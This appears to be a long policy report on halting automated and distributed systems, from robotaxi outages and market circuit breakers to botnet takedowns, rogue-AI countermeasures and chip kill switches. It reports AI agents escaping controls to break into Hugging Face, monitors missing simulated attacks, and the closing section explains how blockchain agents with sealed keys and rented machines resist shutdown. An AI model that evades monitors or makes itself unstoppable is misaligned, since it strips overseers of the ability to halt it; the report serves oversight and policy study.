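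A more sudden stop happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure, which Caixin Global (2026) reported had triggered safety stops across the fleet. Nobody was injured, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis. Whatever the fault, the effect was like that of a failed renewal service, because a single problem halted cars that could each have stopped safely alone.

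San Francisco had two more cases in 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo again paused its service.

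### When stopping everything at once does harm

A car that stops in its lane relies on other traffic to go around it. This is reasonable for one car, but not when a hundred stop together on the same roads, and testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem. Software that other people depend on has the same problem. If the twenty purchasing agents supply twenty hospitals, the hospitals can probably cover for one halted agent by sharing stock, but not for all twenty.

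Simultaneous stops are most likely when every part responds to the same trigger, such as a power cut, a faulty update or a renewal service that has gone down. Operators can reduce the harm by stopping parts in stages. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in phases to avoid adding to the congestion, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A system with leases could give its parts different expiry times so they don't all stop at once. But a staged stop is a mistake if all the parts are doing damage, because some of them keep running for longer. Stock exchanges sometimes halt a whole market at once for this reason.

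Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops tend to cause more collateral damage, and they suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. Finding that measure requires knowing which parts are causing the incident, and an operator who does not know may have to choose between stopping everything and letting the harm continue.

Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by giving different activities different leases. A driverless taxi's permission to accept new passengers could expire after a minute without contact, while its permission to drive could last long enough to finish the trip and park. During an outage, taxis would then gradually leave the streets instead of blocking traffic. This would be unsafe if the driving software were faulty, because the car would need that software to reach a parking space.

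## Trading halts and the control of many independent programs

In a modern stock market, banks, funds and specialised trading firms each control their own trading programs, and nobody controls them all. Professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's financial markets regulator. Orders still have to go through exchanges or other licensed venues, in the name of a firm that the venue can identify. Regulators use both requirements to limit, monitor and stop trading programs, and they wrote many of their current rules after two failures in the United States.

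### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below its previous close. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

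At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. An earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

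High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought some of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the market's volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can grow. Suppose the program sells *s* contracts, and each changes hands *m* times within a minute. This adds *ms* to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09*ms* in the next minute. If *m* is greater than 1/0.09, or about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last. Even a share as small as 9% therefore puts no upper limit on the speed of selling.

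At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. But in the stock market, many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast for the firms to trust the data. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

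Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, a study that used the futures exchange's own records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. They could still have contributed to it, since behaviour that is harmless on a quiet day can speed up a fall when someone else is selling heavily. Although the exchange had a record of every order, it took US prosecutors five years, until 2015, to charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but people still dispute how much his orders mattered.

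### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, by contrast, owned and controlled all the machines that went wrong. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its failure on 1 August 2012 began with an update to the program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to update one of the eight servers that ran the program.

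The new code reused a marker that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Seven servers read the marker correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending child orders without stopping.

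Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks between the market's opening at 9:30 a.m. and about 10:15. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The fault eventually cost Knight more than $460 million.

Knight's computers had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although going back to an earlier version is usually the cautious choice.

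One part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the program sending the child orders. As with the two supervisors at the loading docks, the information and the power to act were in different places. A simple local rule against sending more shares to the market than the customer ordered would have prevented most of the loss. Knight owned all the machines, so a quick stop was possible, but it had not prepared one and had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

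### Who can stop an order, a firm or a market

Controls now exist at several levels. The first two rows of the table give requirements for firms, and the last two describe halts on US stock exchanges.

| Control | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before trading | The broker's software | An order beyond a credit, capital, price or size limit set by the broker | That order |
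| Cancel-all function (EU) | The trading firm, or the exchange in some cases | An emergency decision | Some or all of the firm's unexecuted orders |
| Pause in one stock | The exchanges | A price stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, typically 5% or 10% from its recent average | Trading in that stock for at least five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | All exchanges | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close | All trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

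The SEC adopted the broker check in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, and any order that looks like a mistake or a duplicate. The broker must control the financial checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

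The rule gives no figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. Each bank in the purchasing example also enforces a separate quota, but the twenty quotas add up to an agreed total, and nobody adds up the brokers' thresholds. A fund with five brokers has five limits, and the rule does not cap the risk to the market as a whole. It would not have prevented the E-mini sale, because it covers securities and not futures. It did apply to Knight, which paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

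European rules specify the required controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to set maximum order sizes, price limits and message limits. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit works like a lease measured in actions instead of time, and would suit a fault like Knight's. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in that time, so an alert cannot replace an automatic block.

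The same regulation requires each firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though firms do not need a single button. A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel its own orders, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and cannot do it alone, when the orders are erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

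Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had cancelled all its outstanding orders after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought, and its program would have kept sending new orders until someone stopped it too. The European regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without causing disorderly trading, which is a financial version of the safe stop. This may be difficult for large firms, because a firm that supplies many of the market's buy orders and withdraws them all at once can cause the kind of gap in which shares sold for a cent in 2010.

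### Halting the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. They were not triggered during the flash crash because the lowest threshold was then a 10% fall, and it did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. The current market-wide thresholds took effect in 2013. The halts at 7% and 13% apply only before 3:25 p.m.

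Pauses in individual stocks can make wrong prices harder to correct, as happened on 24 August 2015. Exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses that day, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading.

The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index fell further after some of the halts, but its loss for the day never reached 13%. The market was under more strain than in 2010. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) by SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, the VIX, a measure of how much traders expect share prices to move, averaged 54 during the Covid turmoil, compared with 27 around the flash crash. SIFMA concluded that markets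 had remained resilient.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The US central bank was intervening heavily that month, and four halts are a small sample. The episode does show that exchanges can stop and restart a whole market of independent programs without losing control of it.

China had a much worse experience with trading halts. On 1 January 2016, it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, its index of large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the index fell 5%, trading stopped and resumed, and within minutes the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the same sequence ended the day's trading less than half an hour after the market opened. The authorities withdrew the system that night, after four trading days. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers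 in China* that the halts failed to achieve their aims.

The gap between thresholds is a likely reason. When Chinese trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who needed to sell had to do it at once. In the United States, the gap between the first two thresholds is 6 points, and reaching the second triggers another short pause.

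### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam described how traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices move more. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) with investors who plan ahead and know where the threshold is. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell beforehand. As the market nears the threshold, prices swing more sharply, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker also tends to lower the share price.

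Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions. But they find that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect alone does not justify abolishing halts. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare falling markets, where people sell mainly because they expect others to, to bank runs. A pause might interrupt such a run, though they describe circuit breakers as "ill-understood and understudied".

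March 2020 provides little evidence either way. Three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, one of them almost immediately, so traders had hardly any time to react to an approaching threshold. Only the halt of 18 March followed a gradual fall. China's second threshold fits the theory better, but its market was also in a broader sell-off, and both of its halts happened in the same week.

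### AI in trading

ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing addresses programs that learn. It notes that the EU's main trading rules do not specifically mention AI. ESMA is mainly concerned that a firm may recalibrate a model many times, with each adjustment too small to require a new test, until the program behaves in ways that nobody has tested. It advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. It also expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

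The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed the warnings about the rest and sold $1.4 billion of shares before cancelling the order. Prices fell sharply across the Nordic markets. ESMA now says that traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order, and that firms should check the running total of child orders against the original order, a check that Knight lacked.

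A firm that rents its algorithm remains responsible for it. Its contract should let it suspend or end trading without the supplier's consent, so that it keeps what Hu and Rong call override power. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

These measures deal with one firm at a time, so they don't cover the risk that many firms will rely on the same few AI models and make the same trades at the same moment. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this risk in April 2025. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Such a program could stay within every size and price limit, as the fund manager's program did in 2010.

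### Applying market controls to other software

Market controls check orders rather than code, as do the banks that enforce the purchasing agents' quotas. Such controls work only if every order has to pass a check that identifies who is behind it. Otherwise, an agent that one bank refuses could use another service, and an owner could evade a quota by registering a second agent. Financial regulators can prevent much of this evasion because they license trading firms and venues.

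A market-wide halt also needs a number that everyone accepts as a measure of trouble, such as the S&P 500, which is public and changes by the second. No total is published for the purchasing agents, and none exists for harms such as deception.

Stock markets are unusually easy to stop, too. They close every night and weekend, so all their users plan for periods without trading. Exchanges can also cancel some obviously mistaken trades. A hospital supply system or a taxi fleet has no nightly closure for its users to plan around.

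The magnet effect could appear in any group whose members can predict a shared halt. Suppose the purchasing agents must all halt when their total orders reach 900 units, and the total is now 880. An agent that will need 30 units next week has a reason to order them today, and its order triggers the halt. Individual quotas don't give agents this reason to order early, because one agent's order does not reduce what another may order. Quotas are therefore the better first defence, with a group-wide halt as a backup for failures that quotas miss.

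A halt must also cover anywhere the activity could move. Subrahmanyam showed that when traders expect a halt to close both a main market and a smaller one, some switch to the smaller market in advance, and prices there become more volatile. US exchanges all stop on the same signal, so traders cannot escape a halt by switching exchanges. Cloud companies have no such common signal, and an agent that one company stops may be able to resume at another.

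## Stopping a distributed system from outside

US exchanges can halt every trading program at once because every order has to pass through them. An AI system may have no single point through which all its activity passes. To halt such a system from outside, someone has to find the companies that supply what it needs, such as chips, electricity, network connections or access to a model, and persuade or compel them to cut it off. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call the points where this can be done "intervention levels". Whoever has technical control at a level is its "intervention owner", who doesn't have to be the developer or owner of the AI system.

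### From the chip to the software

Each level allows both narrow and broad stops. The table shows who usually holds the switch and what else a broad stop would halt.

| Level | Usual holder of the switch | Narrow stop | Broad stop and its side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster, with every other job running on it |
| Data centre | Its operator or electricity supplier | Shut down one customer's machines | Cut power to the building, which halts every customer |
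| Network | Internet providers | Block one address | Cut off many addresses, with everyone who uses them |
| Model access | The company that hosts the model | Close one account | Withdraw the model from all its users |
| Software | The business that runs the agent | End one session or one agent | Halt all of the business's agents |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial software-level product, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its work.

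A government can sometimes cut off access to software through the company that controls it. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Other governments may have less control than they think. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that even a European-owned cloud service may depend on American chips, software, models or updates, which leaves it exposed to American orders.

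The right level at which to intervene depends on the incident. If someone is misusing a hosted model, the host can close the account or an internet provider can block the address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, companies may have to coordinate several broad stops. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever gives the order must know where the incident comes from, who owns the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to verify that the stop has worked.

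That information can arrive late. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf expects such attacks to become one of the most common kinds, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under a rule it has since adopted, Axios reports, staff must pause an activity when a monitor raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

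Monitors also miss attacks. According to a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

### Taking command away from a botnet's operators

OpenAI wanted its agents stopped, but other operators may resist. The best evidence on halting software in that case comes from botnets, which are networks of computers hijacked with malicious software, usually without their owners noticing. Botnet operators hide, and they often live in countries that will not arrest them, so defenders usually begin by cutting the link the operators use to send commands.

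A distributed system is easiest to stop from outside when all its machines take orders from central servers. In 2011 the US authorities used a civil complaint, seizure warrants and a temporary restraining order to replace the servers of Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than 2 million computers to steal financial information. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that an FBI agent testified the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%. Internet providers, antivirus companies and the victims themselves did much of the cleaning. The government's substitute server uninstalled the program from only 19,000 machines, whose owners had consented in writing.

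GameOver Zeus was harder to stop because its machines passed commands and stolen banking details to one another. It had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). The Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a non-profit that notifies victims of infections, explained that a machine that lost touch with the others would look for instructions at web addresses it generated automatically, 1,000 of them a week.

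Defenders had to deal with both channels together. Researchers had attacked several botnets of this kind, and some had used backup channels to recover from initially successful attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Researches test resilience of P2P botnets*. Machines infected with Zeus also automatically blocked defenders' servers that contacted them too often.

The takeover began on 30 May 2014. Civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh allowed the FBI to redirect the machines' requests to substitute servers, and the authorities seized many of the fallback addresses. Police forces from more than ten countries took part. The Associated Press' *Judge lets US intercept info* (2014) reported that a government lawyer told the court in June that 350,000 computers were now connected to the government's server, and that the judge granted an injunction after nobody appeared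 for the accused.

By July the operators had lost control of all or nearly all of the active machines. But *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. The other 69% still carried the program, and the operators could have controlled it again if they had found a way to reach it. Keizer, in *Feds declare big win over Cryptolocker ransomware*, reported that the group had been sending out new malicious software since at least 10 July, six weeks after the takeover. The group's new network was more centralised than the old one.

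WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and encrypted people's files, contained its own off switch. In May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it, which required no court order. He did not know what the effect would be. The registration did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and, like any broadcast stop, it did not help machines that could not connect to the address. Versions without the check soon appeared.

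### Deleting the program from other people's machines

Some malicious software accepts a command to remove itself, and investigators who control its servers can send that command. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that other criminals paid to use. They sent the infected machines an update that uninstalled the program on 25 April. But some of the people who knew how to rebuild the network were still free, and by November criminals had revived Emotet by using another botnet, TrickBot, to install it on new machines.

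The removal of PlugX, which ended in January 2025, used the same approach. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used the PlugX program to steal information from companies, governments and dissident groups, according to the Justice Department. French police and the security company Sekoia found that they could order it to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not disturb the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department did not say how many American machines PlugX had infected, so the fraction cleaned is unknown.

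Those warrants replaced the written consent that the FBI had obtained from Coreflood's victims. Most owners did not know their machines were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers. The US warrants did not cover machines in other countries, which needed their own legal arrangements. Ten countries took part under one such framework, sending 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

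Investigators can delete PlugX remotely only because its developers gave it a deletion command and defenders gained control of a server that it took commands from. GameOver Zeus required a digital signature on its most important commands, so taking over its connections did not allow defenders to issue those commands.

### Infections that outlast their operators

Security researchers first detected the Conficker worm in November 2008. Infected machines checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, and later 50,000. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked these addresses every day. The coalition made small errors twice in March 2009, and each time the attackers regained access to part of the network and updated it. The attackers later abandoned Conficker, so it gives an idea of how slowly machines get cleaned when no one is resisting the cleanup.

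*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed more than five years of the machines' attempts to reach those addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the coalition began its work. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. Some countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn their customers, but these had no visible effect on the rate, perhaps because providers saw little point in paying to clean up a network that nobody controlled.

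Asghari and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a machine open to one infection is probably open to others. They compared the internet addresses of machines infected with GameOver Zeus with those of machines infected with Conficker, and found a 15% overlap over six weeks, or 6% when they compared the records day by day.

Mozi continues to spread without an operator. It infects devices such as home routers and video recorders, and every infected device stores a copy of the program and passes it on. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update designed to remove it. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study, although many observers had described the update as a complete takedown. They saw no new versions or instructions.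 The devices were still exploiting old security flaws and trying to report to an address that had gone offline.

Half of the Mozi infections that Mohammed and colleagues tracked lasted less than about ten hours, but a few devices stayed infected throughout the study and held the network together. Just 83 devices appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. The researchers suggest that defenders concentrate on such devices, because doing so could badly disrupt the network's connections. They also warn that Mozi's creators could still revive it. New infections can appear wherever people connect old, insecure equipment. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025.

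Takedowns in general often fade quickly. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research which found that most had little effect after six weeks.

### Growth against removal

A simple model helps to explain why some of these operations succeeded for good and others did not. Suppose that a program has *N*₀ copies, that each copy produces new ones at a rate *g* per day, and that defenders remove copies at a rate *r* per day. If both rates stay constant and act continuously, the number of copies after *t* days is

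*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *e*^((*g* − *r*)*t*).

The number of copies falls only if the daily removal rate, *r*, is greater than the daily growth rate, *g*. Starting from *N*₀ copies, it reaches one after ln(*N*₀) / (*r* − *g*) days. With 10,000 copies, growth of 10% a day and removal of 15% a day, this is 9.21 / 0.05, or about 184 days.

| Growth per day | Removal per day | What happens to 10,000 copies |
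|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | One left after about 92 days |
| 5% | 15% | One left after about 92 days |
| 10% | 15% | One left after about 184 days |
| 10% | 12% | One left after about 460 days |
| 10% | 10% | Still 10,000 |
| 10% | 8% | The number doubles about every 35 days |

Cutting growth from 10% to 5% a day helps exactly as much as raising removal from 15% to 20%. Defenders can therefore gain as much by fixing the security flaws that let a program spread as by finding and removing its copies. A single large removal achieves much less. If defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies in one day and then stop, the remaining 100 grow back to 10,000 in about 46 days.

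The number of devices infected with Mozi held steady, so new infections must have roughly matched removals. The average infection lasted about two days, which means new infections had to replace roughly half the network every day. Deleting Mozi from a router does little good if another device can soon reinfect it.

Conficker had largely run out of vulnerable machines by the time it began to shrink, so it declined slowly mainly because removal was slow. At a decline of 0.9% a week, the number of infected machines would take about 29 years to fall from a million to one.

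Real rates do not stay constant. Growth slows as a program runs out of machines to infect, which helps defenders. But the last copies are usually the hardest to find, and some may be in backups or on machines that are switched off. Defenders also have to estimate *N*, and a count that misses hidden copies will make removal look closer to complete than it is. Since one surviving copy can restart the growth, defenders have to keep monitoring after the count reaches zero.

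### An AI that has spread around the world

Botnets are an imperfect guide to AI. The Mozi botnet can run on home routers, while the most capable AI models need expensive chips, so copies of them can run in far fewer places. But a capable AI might devise new tactics on its own, which a botnet depends on its operators to do.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that an AI outside human control has spread or will soon spread across the world's computers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, so it excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would be better wherever possible.

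A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. However, a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so the chips in a large data centre might survive while the power grid outside failed. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. If the AI recovered from backups, people would have to fight it with little electricity or communications.

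Shutting down the internet would also do great harm, since hospitals, banks, emergency services and armies depend on it. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
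- The operators of the Domain Name System's 13 root servers could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States and the rest in allied countries, which makes this more feasible. But other servers keep copies of the records, so many lookups would work for about another day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.
- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

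In the growth-and-removal model, all three would reduce *g* without increasing *r*. Vermeer points out that people would still have to remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and organise this work without the internet.

Defenders could instead release other AI programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies, which would increase *r* directly. These hunters would need enough independence to defeat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control, which may be impossible. Their owners could give them entire data centres, an advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks programs of this kind are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

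The study concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing that spread is the most important task. It also recommends planning with other countries in advance. Many prepared local and national actions to stop the AI could do more than a single drastic act by one government, with less damage.

Countries may struggle to cooperate if they cannot tell who is responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to find out where the attack came from before they could shape an international response.

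### Preparing a halt through computing hardware

Several proposals would put the means of halting advanced AI in place before an emergency by controlling the chips it depends on. Chips are easier to control than software because people can count them, withhold them and trace them to a few manufacturers. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed an operating licence for chips, similar to Petrie's.

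Governments would also need ways to halt work on chips that have no licence check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which data centres need monitoring, how much computing power a training run may use, and which abilities, such as replicating without human help, should trigger a halt. Controls inside a monitored data centre could include kill switches in the chips and limits on the connections between them. Limiting connections makes it hard to combine thousands of chips to train a large model, but leaves each chip available for smaller jobs. Inspectors could also take measurements from outside the computers to judge what kind of work they are doing.

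A national halt would leave developers in other countries free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous AI advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests that a leader who learns of a catastrophically dangerous system should be able to warn other leaders, so that all of them can shut down systems trained with a similar amount of computing power. It compares this arrangement to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both sides test every hour. Countries would hold regular drills, perhaps by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months.

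Drills would probably be the most useful part of that plan for the people who have to carry it out. They would reveal out-of-date contact details, machines that keep running, and hospitals or other users that cannot cope with even a short stop. But a five-minute drill would not test a halt of several weeks, when customers run out of alternatives and operators have strong reasons to restart.

The main objection to hardware controls concerns who would hold the switch. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) argued that these controls would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users at home and abroad fear that the US government could shut down their computers. That fear also gives other countries a reason to buy chips elsewhere, which would leave the switch able to reach a smaller share of the world's computing power. Sharing the switch among several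 countries might reassure foreign buyers, but some holders could then block a halt that others thought urgent.

Control over chips may also weaken with time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, because developers are adapting their methods to use fewer or weaker chips and the grey market is growing faster than enforcement. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on computing power for training and restrictions on access to finished models. Layered controls also suit AI systems because a model that needed a monitored data centre for training may later run on a few chips that inspectors have not counted.

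## Blockchain agents and AI training networks designed to have no off switch

Unlike botnet operators, who hide from the owners of the machines they infect, some developers openly try to build software that nobody can stop, including themselves. Some build AI agents on blockchain infrastructure, and others build networks that train AI models on many owners' machines. They put the software's money, secrets and computing on separate systems that resist interference, so a government may find no single supplier that can cut it off.

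### Putting an agent beyond its owner's reach

If the owner of a purchasing agent wants to give up control of it permanently, the money can't stay in a bank, because the bank could block the agent's payments. With a blockchain account, or wallet, anyone who knows the private key (a long secret number) can make payments. The owner can also put money into a smart contract, which pays out whenever its written conditions hold.

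An owner who knows the private key can still spend the money, so the agent has to generate its own key inside sealed hardware, where nobody can read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, so outsiders can check that it matches the published code. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he whose social media password and wallet key were created inside a sealed Intel chip. While the agent ran, no developer could post or make payments as it. A timer would eventually return control to people, but a developer could build such an agent without the timer.

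Whoever owns the agent's computer can still cut the power. Rented-machine networks, which developers call decentralised physical infrastructure networks or DePIN, reduce this risk by paying many independent owners to run jobs. Smart contracts match the jobs to machines and handle payment. If one owner unplugs a machine, the agent can restart on another, as long as it has saved its memory and can recover its keys. One such network, Phala, also uses sealed hardware.

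Hu and Rong describe six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the rented-machine network, the sealed hardware and the agent itself. They use the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which these layers resist intervention, termination or collapse. An agent's hardness is greater if it runs on many widely spread machines, if it alone controls its keys, if changing the rules requires wide agreement, if nobody can alter its code, and if it does not depend on one provider for its resources.

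Hu and Rong argue that, at each layer, the people who might receive a stop order cannot carry it out. A cable company cannot read encrypted traffic. The operator of a validator, one of the computers that approve a blockchain's transactions, would break the network's rules by rejecting a valid transaction. The owner of a rented machine cannot see inside the sealed hardware to tell which job is the agent's.

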